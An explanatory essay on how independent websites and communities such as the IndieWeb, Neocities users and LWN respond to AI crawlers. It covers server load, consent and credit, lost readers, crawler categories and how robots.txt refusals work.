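# How independent web communities respond to AI scraping

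## Independent websites and the crawlers that visit them

AI scraping is the automated collection of web pages by companies that train AI models or run AI assistants. These companies use crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages by following links. An independent site is a website that a person or small group runs at an address they control, outside the large platforms. Large platforms and news publishers can license their pages to AI companies or sue them, but owners of independent sites rarely can. They rely instead on a mix of requests, community rules and technical obstacles. The oldest of these measures is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a site in which the owner asks named crawlers to stay out of some or all of it. Whether any of these measures works depends on which program is visiting and what the owner wants to prevent.

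### The communities

The IndieWeb is a movement whose members publish on their own domains before copying their posts to platforms. It formed in 2011 at a series of conferences called IndieWebCamp. Its home page describes a community of personal sites whose members own their domain, use it as their main online identity and own what they publish there.

Many people follow some IndieWeb practices without using the name. Hobbyists build personal pages by hand and put them on hosts such as Neocities, which Kyle Drake launched in 2013 to revive the amateur web of the 1990s. They meet in forums and groups such as the 32-Bit Cafe. The blog essay *What is the IndieWeb?* recommends the Cafe's list of tools and communities, and uses "IndieWeb" as an umbrella term that also covers the "small web" and the "old web". Independent blog hosts such as Micro.blog, which Manton Reece started in 2017, serve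 writers who want their own address without having to maintain a server. Open-source projects such as GNOME and KDE, which make desktop software for Linux, run their own servers for code, bug reports and documentation. The fediverse consists of social networks made of separately run servers that exchange posts. Mastodon is the best known of these networks.

These groups differ in who can refuse a crawler. The owner of a personal site decides alone. On a Mastodon server or a blog host, an administrator decides for everyone who writes there. A fediverse post is also sent to other servers, whose administrators may decide differently.

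### What the platforms own

Someone who publishes on a platform uses an address that the platform controls. In 2009 Yahoo closed GeoCities, a free host that had held some 38 million pages at its peak, and the addresses of its pages stopped working. The IndieWeb's home page still lists companies shutting down and losing their users' data as a reason to join.

The platform also controls access to its audience and can change the terms. For example, Reddit announced on 30 September 2026 that on 13 November it would drop RSS, the format that lets people follow new posts in a feed reader. Public access to its API, the interface through which outside programs read the site, is to end in March 2027. Reddit blamed AI scraping and told people who follow communities they do not moderate that "there is no replacement" (Constantin, 2026, *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*). The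 software developer Jeff Johnson planned to leave on the day the feeds stopped, and his biggest regret was having to shut down the Reddit forum where he supports his own product (Tsai, 2026, *Reddit to Remove RSS*). He also doubted the explanation, since Reddit already limited how often programs could request its feeds and could have tightened the limit.

Reddit sells access to the same posts. In February 2024, as the company prepared to list its shares, the technology news site 404 Media found in the filing that Reddit planned to keep selling users' content to companies that train language models. Reuters had just reported a contract with Google worth $60 million a year. Shareholders have since come to count on licensing. In the summer of 2026, Reddit reported quarterly sales up 61% but no new data deals, and its shares fell 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack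 of AI deals* (2026).

A second deal affected bloggers more directly. Automattic owns Tumblr and runs WordPress.com, the hosted version of the WordPress blogging software. 404 Media's *Tumblr and WordPress to Sell Users’ Data to Train AI Tools* describes internal documents that show Automattic preparing to supply users' posts to OpenAI and to Midjourney, which makes an image generator. A Tumblr product manager wrote that staff had compiled all public posts from 2014 to 2023 and had mistakenly included private posts on public blogs, posts from deleted blogs and unanswered questions. It was unclear whether Tumblr had already sent any of this data.

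Moving a site to one's own server helps less if its software still sends data to a platform. One writer, listing other hosts in *Alternatives to WordPress.com and Tumblr*, believed that self-hosted WordPress sites were unaffected, even those using Automattic's Jetpack plug-in. But *Automattic Is Doing Some Weird Stuff With Users’ Public Data* points out that Jetpack automatically enrolled self-hosted sites in a separate bulk feed of public posts. Automattic said it was winding down access to that feed.

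Ben Werdmuller, a longtime IndieWeb developer, argued in *Platforms are selling your work to AI vendors with impunity* that if every platform is likely to sell its users' posts, the only way to object is to publish on self-hosted software. He acknowledged that AI companies can still scrape any public website directly. A licence can also give authors some control that scraping does not. An unnamed source told Fortune (2024) that Google has to delete its copy of a Reddit post when the author deletes the original. A blogger whose page a crawler has copied has no such contract.

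### From a blog post to a model

Suppose someone publishes a post on her own domain about repairing an old radio. A crawler finds the address through a link on another page. If it is well behaved, it reads her robots.txt file first. If nothing there forbids the visit, it requests the page much as a browser would. The request includes a user agent, the name a browser or crawler gives for itself. Her server sends the page and usually logs the visit.

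Some AI companies send their own crawlers. Many training sets also draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Because it publishes its files, outsiders can trace a post further on its way to a training set. Common Crawl says that its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, limits how fast it sends requests to any one server, and gives priority to addresses near the core of the web's network of links. A blog with few links to it is therefore a low priority, but it can still be crawled. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages gathered from 40.8 million hosts in about two weeks, an average of roughly 51 pages per host. Of the addresses, 479 million had not appeared in any earlier crawl.

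The archive then holds the post in more than one form. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on building training data, explains that WARC files preserve the server's raw response with the page's HTML, WET files hold only the plain text, and WAT files hold metadata. Common Crawl does not alter a WARC file after writing it, so the June copy stays the same even if the author corrects or deletes her post in July.

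Next, the builders of a dataset turn the copy into clean text. They usually start from the raw WARC file so they can choose for themselves what counts as the body of the page and what is menu, footer or advertisement. Then they sort the text by language. *FineWeb2* (2025) builds a multilingual dataset from nearly a hundred Common Crawl snapshots, using the about 60% of documents that failed an earlier project's test for English.

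This stage removes most documents. For *CuraWeb* (2026), an English dataset, the developers compared digital fingerprints of every document in twelve years of Common Crawl and kept one copy of each, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. They then removed a further 2.3 billion using a list of spam and adult sites. The radio post would probably survive both steps, since it is not spam and is unlikely to duplicate anything except copies of itself from other years' crawls, one of which would be kept. Neither step checks whether its author wanted it in the dataset. A refusal must either have taken effect earlier, at the crawl, or reach the developers some other way.

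The last stage is training. The large commercial developers publish little about it, but *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model in detail. Its developers combined web pages with academic papers, code and other text into a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). During training, the model predicts each next token, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers according to the error. The smaller Olmo 3 model made about one pass through the mix. If the radio post is about 1,300 tokens long, it made up about one part in 4.5 billion of what the model processed. Its influence would be tiny and spread across the whole model, so nobody could later remove it as they would delete a file. Fox (2026) reminds site owners in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that blocking a training crawler today affects only future training.

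### The same post as an answer

The post can also reach an AI product without being used for training. A year later, a stranger with the same radio asks an assistant how to replace a capacitor. The assistant's software searches for relevant pages and gives the model their text along with the question. Giving a model fetched or indexed pages when it answers, rather than training it on them, is called grounding. It does not change the model's internal numbers, and the answer may link to the post.

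An assistant can take a page's text from an index that a crawler built days or weeks earlier, or it can request the page when a user asks a question. If it uses the index, Fox notes, nothing visits the site at that moment, and the site's author sees no trace of the question in her log. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one small site's logs, distinguishes crawls that feed an index from fetches ChatGPT makes during a conversation and from visits by human readers who click a link in an answer.

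If the author blocks the crawler that feeds an index, her post drops out as the company refreshes the index, and it can reappear if she later lets the crawler back in. Blocking or readmitting a crawler does not change a model that has already trained on the post.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) raises the possibility that a page ChatGPT fetches for a user could enter later training data through the record of that user's chat. How often this happens is unclear.

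### Four kinds of visitor

A site owner who reads her log will find that AI companies send several programs under different names. A training crawler gathers pages for training AI models; OpenAI's is GPTBot. A search crawler gathers pages for a search index, including the indexes AI assistants use, as OAI-SearchBot does for ChatGPT. A user-triggered fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User, fetches a page because someone asked an AI assistant a question that needs it. Cloudflare's *Bot reference*, a list kept by a company that filters traffic for many websites, sorts the main names in much the same way:

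| Company | Training crawler | Search crawler | User-triggered fetcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

An undeclared scraper is an automated collector that does not identify itself and usually presents itself as an ordinary browser, so it does not appear in any such list.

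These categories largely determine which kind of refusal can work. Robots.txt addresses crawlers by name, so it suits programs that identify themselves and whose operators have promised to comply. GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot both qualify, and OpenAI treats their settings as independent, so a site owner can refuse training and stay in ChatGPT's search results. The company warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts the request. Perplexity takes a similar position on its own fetcher, while Anthropic says that all three of its programs comply, according to a comparison by Search Engine Journal. To keep out a fetcher that ignores robots.txt, an owner has to set the server to reject requests that carry the fetcher's name.

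Neither method stops an undeclared scraper, since both rely on crawlers identifying themselves truthfully. Undeclared scrapers do not come only from disreputable companies. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new protocol, cites an August 2025 Cloudflare report that Perplexity had used undeclared user agents and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that disallowed its declared crawler. Site owners can then only judge visitors by their behaviour or put an obstacle in front of everybody, including human readers.

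Any program can call itself GPTBot, so a crawler's name doesn't prove who runs it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the network addresses their crawlers use, so site owners can check whether a visitor is genuine. Some crawlers collect pages for both search and training. According to *terms.txt*, these mixed-use bots account for more than a third of the crawler requests that could be classified, and an owner who blocks one to avoid training may also disappear from search results.

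### Access, use and load

Site owners who say they want to "block AI" may mean any of three things. They may want to control access, meaning whether a program gets the page at all. They may care about use, meaning what a company does with the text once it has it. Or they may have no objection to the access or the use and only want to keep the load on their server manageable.

Anthropic's instructions to site owners include separate controls for access, use and load. Site owners can use a `Disallow` line in robots.txt to ask ClaudeBot not to fetch their pages. Since 30 October 2026, the company has also recognised a signal that means "no AI training", which concerns how the pages are used. To reduce load, site owners can set a delay between requests with `Crawl-delay`, an unofficial addition to robots.txt that Anthropic supports. With a delay of one second, a crawler needs almost three hours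 to fetch a site of 10,000 pages, but it still gets every page.

Independent sites can object to AI crawlers for different reasons. A poet may want her site to appear in a search index but not be used for training. Blocking access would be too broad a response, since she objects only to one use of her work. A statement about use would address that objection, but it does not govern how anyone obtains the text. *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025), an early proposal that would let a site declare `ai=n,search=y`, makes that limit explicit. The volunteers who run a code server may instead be concerned about load. Their licence already lets anyone copy the code, but their software generates a page on request for each file at each past revision, so a crawler that follows every link can keep a small machine busy with pages no person will open. A promise not to train on those pages would not reduce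 the load.

Owners also cannot always combine these controls. Fox warns Cloudflare's customers that blocking AI training at the network also stops the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft from indexing the site for search. A separate setting that only disallows training lets them continue indexing. Anthropic cautions owners against blocking its IP addresses because ClaudeBot then cannot read robots.txt, and the company does not guarantee that the opt-out will hold.

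## What independent site owners object to, and where they disagree

Independent site owners have three main complaints about AI companies. Crawlers overload their servers, the companies use their work without permission or credit, and AI answers may keep readers from visiting. The complaint about server load has the best evidence. Some people who share these complaints still choose not to block crawlers, and others doubt that the IndieWeb should define itself by what it opposes.

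### Load

In *Webspace Invaders*, Matthias Ott (2026) describes how his personal blog lost some of its readers when his hosting provider reacted to crawler traffic. The provider, a shared host, had taken a flood of requests for a deliberate attack and blocked entire countries without telling him, including Canada, Brazil, India and Japan. A friend in Canada could not open the site, though it loaded normally for Ott. His logs showed millions of requests over a couple of days. Many carried the user agents of crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and others came from addresses in Singapore and Shenzhen. Ott then spent several weeks moving to a server where nobody else can add such a filter.

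Scraper traffic has grown at LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. In January 2025 its editor, Jonathan Corbet, wrote that only a small fraction of the site's traffic still served human readers. Bots sometimes sent requests from hundreds of network addresses at once, and each address stayed below the limit at which LWN's software would have blocked it. About a third of the traffic was useless even to the scrapers, which requested the unencrypted version of a page and never followed the redirect to the encrypted one. By early 2026 Corbet counted close to a million addresses in a single morning. That summer, when someone suggested reporting every abusive address to its network, Corbet asked how he was supposed to send two million reports.

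Being small and obscure does not protect a site from scrapers. A person who writes as lux runs a server where a few friends keep code, backups and grocery lists. The server received requests from 2,040,670 different IP addresses in 24 hours, according to lux's account in OSnews' *the day i logged 1 in every 2000 public ipv4*.

AI crawlers also take up the time of the people who keep servers running. Drew DeVault, who runs the code host SourceHut, wrote that for months he had spent 20% to 100% of his time each week dealing with them instead of working on the company's own plans. Jeremy Keith's *Denial* quotes him alongside the Wikimedia Foundation and calls the traffic an attack on the best parts of the web. Ben Werdmuller, commenting on *Denial*, added that crawlers bring a site none of the financial support that real users might.

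### Why a page of code history costs so much

The most detailed figures come from git.kernel.org, where developers publish the source code of Linux. They use Git, a system that records every change to a project as a "commit". Anyone can clone the project, which means copying its whole history in one operation to explore on their own computer. The site also offers each commit as a web page, which the server builds only when someone requests it. A program called cgit looks up the commit, works out which lines changed and formats the result as HTML.

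It's FOSS's *AI Crawlers Are Bleeding The Linux Kernel Repo's Compute Power* reports a comparison of the two routes by Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the servers. Cloning the main Linux repository takes about 200 seconds of processor time on the server. Fetching the same 1.48 million commits page by page takes 280 hours, about 5,000 times as much. The server also holds 922 forks, which are parallel versions of the project that share most of its history. A crawler that fetched every commit in every fork would use 258,160 hours of processor time and get a worse copy of the data than it could have cloned for free.

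Borisov reports in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* that the site gets about 6 million requests a day for commit pages, and that Anubis, a proof-of-work challenge, stops about two-thirds of them. The remaining 2 million pages, at roughly 0.7 seconds each, would keep about 16 processor cores busy around the clock. This fits Ryabitsev's report that 14 to 16 of the site's 90 cores do nothing except build commit pages for scrapers. Simon Willison (2026) quotes him in *Creepy crawlies* as saying that this is more than the site uses for all legitimate traffic, including clones. Willison has the same worry about his own software, Datasette, which also serves a huge number of crawlable pages.

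Scraper traffic varies widely around the average. During one bad spell in August 2026, Ryabitsev, posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, reported about 40,000 requests a minute and a third of the site's capacity going to scrapers. The servers handled the load, but he apologised to colleagues for answering his email late.

Websites normally handle heavy traffic with a cache, which stores finished pages so the server doesn't have to rebuild them for each visitor. But a cache only helps when several visitors request the same address, and scrapers on git.kernel.org request commits more or less at random. With 1.48 million commits in each of 922 forks, there are well over a billion commit pages, and cgit has further addresses for patches, plain text and different ways of displaying the changes. Most requests are therefore for pages that nobody has requested recently, so the server has to build them.

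A better-designed cache could avoid some of this work. The forks share most of their commits, so a conventional cache stores the same list of changes many times under different addresses. Varnish Software, which makes caching software, built a demonstration in which cgit splits each page in two. The server builds a simple frame for each fork, and all the forks share one stored copy of the part that takes more work to generate. The demonstration serves 924 fork names from a single clone, so it shows that the method works but not how much work it would save under real scraping. Ryabitsev has considered the simpler option of building the pages for older commits once and keeping them on disk.

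Other visitors can cause this kind of load too. Ryabitsev also complains about "shallow" clones, which leave out most of the history but still require the server to gather about a gigabyte of scattered data, compress it and hold it in memory during the download. One such request is harmless, but twenty at once, which is common when automated testing systems start up together, are a heavy burden.

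Human readers of Wikipedia tend to want the same popular articles, while crawlers also fetch articles that hardly anyone opens. Ott cites Wikimedia's figure that bots account for 65% of its most resource-consuming traffic. Keith quotes the foundation as saying that its systems can absorb sudden surges of human interest but that the volume of scraper traffic is "unprecedented".

### Who is sending the traffic

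Site owners usually blame AI companies but often cannot prove it. Ott found company names in his log, but any program can copy a name. Corbet calls the user agent "pure fiction" for most of LWN's traffic. In the replies to Ryabitsev-Prime, one person asked whether the requests came from AI training, and another answered that this was a best guess from limited information. In an openDemocracy interview republished by Naked Capitalism as *AI Chatbots Attacks May End the Internet as We Know It* (2026), Grant Slater, a developer at the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, says the project is "at constant war" with scrapers and that he assumes they are collecting training data.

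The uncertainty comes largely from residential proxies, which route requests through home internet connections so that they seem to come from ordinary households. Wikimedia's *Dr Strangebot*, the description of a talk at its 2026 hackathon, links the rise of these proxies to scrapers that ignore both robots.txt and the foundation's policies. On git.kernel.org, a typical scraper address makes four or five requests and never returns, so it has gone by the time Ryabitsev can tell that it was a scraper.

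In July 2026 the FBI seized one such service, NetNut. A reader told Corbet that a colleague who tracks proxy networks had seen lwn.net in data about NetNut's attacks. This is good evidence that some of LWN's load came through a commercial proxy service, but it does not show who the customers were. They could be AI developers, companies that sell data to them, or someone else. If they are not the companies that have promised to obey robots.txt, those promises will do little for LWN.

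Figures for the web as a whole look milder. In Cloudflare's 2025 review, which Ott cites, AI bots made 4.2% of requests for web pages, and Googlebot, which gathers pages for both search and training, made another 4.5%. On git.kernel.org, by contrast, only about 2% of daily requests are likely to be human. An average across much of the web can hide servers like that one, and scrapers that pass as browsers may not be counted as AI bots. *An update on the scraper situation*, LWN's 2026 follow-up to an article from early 2025, reports that the problem is still growing.

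### Consent and credit

Some site owners would object to AI companies using their writing without consent even if the crawlers put no strain on their servers. Herman, the founder of the blog host Bear, says that AI companies violate writers' consent in how they use the writing and, separately, that their scrapers knock sites offline. *Note on “AI”*, a hidde.blog post by someone who is on the IndieWeb "to connect, as a human, to other humans", calls training on copyrighted work large-scale theft from the people who did the work. The post argues that this is built into the technology, since OpenAI told the UK Parliament that it could not train leading models without such material.

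The argument assumes that someone who puts a page on the open web invites people to read it, link to it and learn from it. That invitation does not extend to a company that copies the page to build a product, pays nothing and may compete with the author. The best reply is that the open web has never worked by individual permission. Search engines and archives also copied everything they could reach, and few bloggers minded. Site owners who all object to the load on their servers can still disagree about training. One person who answered Corbet's complaint about scrapers was "beyond livid" about the load on his server but had no objection to companies training on his public posts. He compared the training to a request decades earlier to put his newsgroup messages on a CD.

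Credit matters especially to people who build sites by hand, because it is often all they expect in return for their work. A member of the 32-Bit Cafe forum, evidently the blogger Coyote, gives an example in the thread *AI & the small Web*. Coyote wanted visitors to be able to filter a page of essays without JavaScript, found a version by someone called Solaria, and turned it into a template that credits her. Others now use the template and credit Coyote, so visitors to their sites can follow the links back to Solaria. Someone who gets the same code from a language model also benefits from other people's work, but cannot find out who they are or thank them. Paying for training data would not resolve this objection unless AI companies' products also named the sources. An assistant that fetches a page and links to it meets part of the objection, but a model that reproduces a technique from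 training usually cannot.

A link does not satisfy an owner who wanted no involvement at all. Another member of the forum, who runs baccyflap.com, asked ChatGPT what a baccyflap was to find out whether his robots.txt had kept OpenAI out. It first described a tobacco pocket on a flat cap, which he called complete nonsense. When he asked for the source, it changed its answer to a Bakelite tobacco container and listed his site among the references. He wrote to OpenAI, which maintained that its crawler respects robots.txt. Both sides could be right, because although the citation shows that ChatGPT had found the site somehow, a user-triggered fetcher or a search index could have supplied it without any training on his pages.

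### Lost readers

In *Dance like the bots aren't watching?* (2024), Les Orchard recalls that when he blogged his ideas, people found them through Google or a feed reader, and some wrote back. If only bots read his blog, and they neither reply nor send people who will, he cannot see why those rewards would continue. A licensing payment could make up for the advertising a news publisher would lose from the same missing visits, but it would be of no use to Orchard, who fears losing correspondents.

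Visits from search engines began to decline before AI answers appeared. Manton Reece of Micro.blog observed in *Dark forest of the web* (2024) that Google was sending fewer readers to blogs "even without AI". He cited the journalist Nilay Patel's forecast of "Google Zero", the point at which Google sends sites no visitors at all. Reece proposes new search engines that return plain lists of links to real blogs and filter out spam. birchtree.me's *what even is the web* is less gloomy. It predicts that the fall in search traffic will hurt but not be a "knockout blow", and argues that people on the indie web underrate how much they still gain from Google.

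The fear of losing readers to AI answers is harder to test than the complaint about server load, because server logs don't record people who never visited. It also conflicts with the other complaints. An owner who blocks every AI crawler to protect her work gives up the readers who might have followed a link from an AI answer.

### Whether opposing AI defines the indie web

The 32-Bit Cafe thread is mostly about whether people should use AI to make their sites, and members' reasons for refusing go well beyond scraping. In the earlier part of *AI & the small Web*, they mention environmental damage, the treatment of workers, harm to mental health and plagiarism. Several think a generated page defeats the purpose of a personal site, and one compared it to bringing an IKEA bowl to a ceramics class. Only plagiarism directly concerns crawlers, but the other reasons help explain why people would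 not want to contribute to a model even if doing so did them no harm.

Other members answer that AI helps beginners get onto the independent web. One had tried to install forum software on a small computer but found nothing useful on Google because he did not know the term "SSH", a way of controlling one computer from another. ChatGPT gave him the term and the commands, which he then looked up himself. Another learned to run his own server this way and says programming forums were full of gatekeeping. Both would rather see someone build a site with a chatbot's help than give up.

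Coyote answers that other people lose out when a beginner asks a chatbot in private instead of posting on a forum. On a forum, the person who answers gains practice and perhaps a friend, and later visitors can find the exchange. This argument persuaded at least one member, who had been using Claude to fix her blog's styling and now planned to ask people or write up her solutions. Another member suggested publishing guides to whatever members had needed to ask a language model.

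This reflects Coyote's broader view of what the indie web is for. A post on the journal osteophage, apparently Coyote's, separates technological independence, such as having a domain name and being able to move one's data, from independence from exploitation. The post argues that someone can have one without the other, though many people treat the first as the way to achieve the second. Automattic, for example, offers custom domains but also sold users' data for AI training. The post adds that people who cannot afford a domain still deserve a place on the web. If freedom from exploitation is the main goal, and language models depend on taking people's work without credit, then the models conflict with the indie web no matter how independently someone hosts a site.

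Khürt Williams took the other side in *The Indie Web Is Not Defined by Its Enemies*, a post on his site Island in the Net. In the passage that Nicholas Ferrell quotes in *Re; The Indie Web Is Not Defined by Its Enemies* (2026), Williams defines the indie web by what people do, which is to own their publishing, control their data, and connect through open standards and handmade links. He writes that this identity "does not require a villain." Ferrell agrees and adds that there is good writing on Substack and on sites that Automattic hosts, while a small independent site can be dull or inhumane. A movement that only names its opponents gives newcomers no reason to prefer what it makes.

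Williams's definition of the indie web does not keep AI out of the discussion, though he is persuasive about what attracts people to a movement. If the indie web consists of people who control their data, then a company that copies their pages against their wishes is a problem by his own standard, and so is a tool that replaces handmade links with answers that have no visible source. Coyote's case against language models also has a gap, because it rests partly on how companies currently build them. It would be weaker against a model trained only on work that writers had offered, with credit. Some Cafe members would still object to such a model, because they want people to write their own pages.

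### Reasons not to block

A site owner can oppose AI and still choose not to block its crawlers. Brennan Kenneth Brown has written six long articles criticising generative AI, yet brennan.day's *Apathetic, Intentionally* (2026) explains why his site does not block scrapers. He regards robots.txt as etiquette that companies can ignore. He also expects the industry to collapse, since no major company in it makes a profit and, in his view, people overrate the models. His main reason is that his time is limited, and he would rather be known for what he loves than for what he opposes. He recommends that people write for human readers, follow each other through RSS and join webrings, which are groups of sites that link to one another. lmnt.me's *Building a Stronger Web Without AI* makes a similar argument and dismisses poisoning one's art against scrapers as busywork.

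Brown's forecast is the weakest part of his case. Models have improved quickly since he wrote in February 2026, and LWN has found more scraping since then. But if blocking rarely works and takes time away from writing, he has reason enough to ignore crawlers whatever happens to the companies. His links and webrings also address the loss of readers more directly than a block would. The objection is that site owners can ignore crawlers only while their servers stay up. Ryabitsev and DeVault could not have ignored theirs, and Ott did not know he had a problem until a friend wrote to him.

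Brown has changed his mind on related questions. In *building the good web*, on brennan.day, he accepts Coyote's criticism that his definitions of the IndieWeb were "unduly narrow" and mentions that he joined the movement only in December 2025.

Mataroa, a small blog host, has to decide whether to block AI scrapers for all its writers. It does not currently block them because it does not want to offer something that "works only half of the time", though it may do so later. Mataroa cannot check whether companies obey robots.txt. A proof-of-work challenge makes it expensive to crawl millions of sites but will not stop an operator who is determined to crawl a particular one. Cloudflare's blocking is probably the most effective, but scrapers sometimes get past it, and Mataroa is reluctant to rely on a company that already handles about a fifth of web traffic.

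A partial defence can still be worth having. At git.kernel.org, a challenge that stops two-thirds of the requests saves a great deal of work. A request in robots.txt also takes a host almost no effort, and some large companies do comply. Mataroa's standard makes more sense as a rule about what a host promises, because a writer who believes that her host blocks AI may publish something she would otherwise have kept private. Norris Byrd, who blogs on Mataroa, gave a different reason for avoiding challenges in a comment. His father reads the blog on an old phone that would probably fail one, and Byrd would rather accept some scraping than shut him out.

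Molly White, who has worked on freely licensed projects for over a decade, argues more generally in *Fighting bots is fighting humans* that no test reliably separates people from programs, so any attempt to admit only humans will let some bots through and put obstacles in front of everyone. She does protect her own site against floods of traffic. Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* warns that people who spent decades defending an open internet now cheer when sites restrict access, as long as it hurts AI companies. Both arguments are stronger against restrictions meant to prevent training than against measures that keep an overloaded site running, since nobody can use a site that has gone down.

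### Four aims

The people in these disputes want different things, and a measure that serves one aim can fail another. Corbet wants less load, but he also wants the whole world to be able to read LWN. He rejected a reader's suggestion to show articles only to people who log in, and he has made an effort to keep the site usable without JavaScript. Ott notes that feeding garbage text to scrapers does nothing about bandwidth, though it may address what he sees as a copyright violation.

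Some measures are also a form of protest. LWN's staff joked about giving bots only text that recommends an LWN subscription as the solution to every world problem. Reece, however, called inserting text into posts to confuse bots "a bad precedent". For people who want to protest, a refusal may still be useful even if crawlers ignore it, because other people can see it.

Each of these aims needs its own test:

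| Aim | A measure succeeds if | It can still fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Less load | the server spends less work on crawlers and stays available to readers | companies promise not to train on the pages but keep fetching them |
| No training use | the text stays out of training data | the site blocks every crawler, but someone else has already copied the page |
| Continued discovery | people can still find and open the site | the defence also stops search crawlers or human readers |
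| Public protest | other people can see that the owner refuses | the server quietly drops requests and nobody learns of the objection |

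## How robots.txt refuses AI crawlers, and which ones obey

Robots.txt is the easiest way for a site owner to refuse crawlers, but it works only on those whose operators choose to follow it. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994, when the main worry was crawlers overloading servers. It remained an informal convention until 2022, when Koster, Illyes and colleagues published *RFC 9309*, an internet standard with exact rules for reading the file. They warn that these rules "are not a form of access authorization". A server with a robots.txt file will still send a disallowed page to any program that requests it.

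### From the file to a decision

A crawler that follows the standard first requests `/robots.txt` from the top level of the site. Each host needs its own file, so rules at example.org do not cover blog.example.org. If the server returns the file, the crawler must follow every rule it can parse. If the server returns an error in the 400s, such as "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the error is in the 500s, which means the server itself has failed, the crawler must not fetch anything, although after about 30 days it may treat the file as missing.

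This treatment of errors can cause problems for owners who also run a firewall. If the firewall answers every request from a crawler with error 403, "forbidden", the crawler cannot read robots.txt either, and the standard then allows it to try every page. The firewall still blocks those requests as long as it recognises the crawler. But if the crawler later arrives from an address the firewall does not know, the crawler will not have read any rule against the visit.

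The file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more `User-agent` lines, which name crawlers, followed by `Allow` and `Disallow` lines, which give paths. A crawler looks for its own name, ignoring case, and combines all the groups that name it. It uses the wildcard group, which has an asterisk in place of a name, only if no group names it. General rules in the wildcard group therefore do not apply to a crawler that has its own group.

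The crawler compares each path in its group with the beginning of the address it wants to fetch. If several paths match, it follows the rule with the longest path. If an `Allow` and a `Disallow` path are equivalent, the crawler should follow the `Allow`. If no path matches, it may fetch the page.

Suppose the author of the radio-repair post wants to appear in AI search results but objects to training. She also keeps rough notes under `/notes/` that she would rather nobody indexed, apart from some finished ones about radios. Her file could look like this:

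```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
User-agent: Claude-SearchBot
Disallow: /notes/
Allow: /notes/radio/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /notes/
```

The top group names GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. The group's only rule disallows `/`, which matches every address on the site, so GPTBot requests no pages.

OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, uses the middle group. It may fetch the post at `/2026/old-radio`, because no path in its group matches. Both paths match `/notes/radio/valves`, but `/notes/radio/` takes precedence because it is longer (13 characters, against 7 for `/notes/`), so the crawler may fetch that page too. It may not fetch `/notes/shopping`.

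Suppose a company launches a training crawler called NewBot. No group names it, so it follows the wildcard group. It has to stay out of everything under `/notes/`, including the radio notes, because the `Allow` line belongs to a group for other crawlers. But it may fetch the radio post and the rest of the site, even though the author meant to refuse training, because she had never heard of NewBot and so hadn't named it in the file.

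A site's rule for GPTBot matters even if GPTBot seldom visits, because when a site admits both GPTBot and OpenAI's search crawler, OpenAI may use the results of a single crawl for search and for training. A new rule can take up to 24 hours to work, since the standard lets crawlers reuse a stored copy of the file for that long.

The file does not restrict Googlebot, which the author cannot disallow without risking her place in Google's search results. Google instead offers Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses. By adding a `Disallow` line under that name, she can ask Google not to use her pages for some of its generative models while still letting Googlebot fetch them. Apple has a similar name, Applebot-Extended. Both names extend a protocol about access to cover how pages are used, and each company decides which uses its own name covers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues,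 2025) cites evidence that Google-Extended did not at first keep pages out of training for Google's AI search results.

A small mistake in robots.txt can cancel a refusal, and the owner gets no warning. Liu and colleagues found errors in about 1% of the files they read, such as a path that does not begin with a slash. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, requested the files of 600 startup companies, and 11 of the 496 they could parse were ordinary web pages at the robots.txt address. Those pages contain no rules for crawlers, so every crawler is allowed. The file is also public, and anyone can use it to find a directory the owner hoped to keep quiet, so private pages need a password.

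### Why a list of names falls behind

Most site owners copy a block list from another site, install a plug-in that maintains one, or use a service such as Dark Visitors, which catalogues AI crawlers and updates its customers' robots.txt files. Thunderbit, a company that makes scraping software, says a comprehensive list for 2026 has about 25 names.

These lists go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues used 24 names for their study, drawn mainly from the Dark Visitors catalogue in 2024. By October 2026, the list that Mehri and colleagues tested included Claude-SearchBot, Claude-User and Perplexity-User, none of which was among the 24. A site owner who copied the older list and never updated it has no rule for these three, but still has one for anthropic-ai, which Mehri and colleagues class as a legacy name. Keeping that rule is harmless, but it makes the file seem to cover more than it does.

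Better maintenance shortens this delay but doesn't remove it. After a company launches a crawler, someone has to notice it, work out what it is for, add it to a list and get the new list onto each site. Meanwhile, the crawler can fetch pages. If its operator never says that it collects training data, nobody has a reason to add it to the list.

An owner can avoid the problem by reversing the file, so that the wildcard group refuses everyone and named groups admit the crawlers she wants. New training crawlers that obey the file would then stay out from their first visit, but so would any new search engine, archive or university project that she might have welcomed, which is a serious loss for a small site that people already struggle to find. Fewer than 2% of the popular sites in Liu's study had a wildcard rule against all crawlers. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training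 preferences* announced a shared training opt-out on 30 October 2026. The opt-out would relieve owners of some of this list-keeping, at least for the companies that take part.

### How many sites refuse

Refusals first surged after August 2023, when OpenAI announced GPTBot, giving site owners a name to list in robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit by Longpre and colleagues of the sites behind widely used training sets, recorded a rapid rise in restrictions over 2023 and 2024. According to a summary by Mehri and colleagues, OpenAI's crawlers faced more restrictions than other developers' crawlers.

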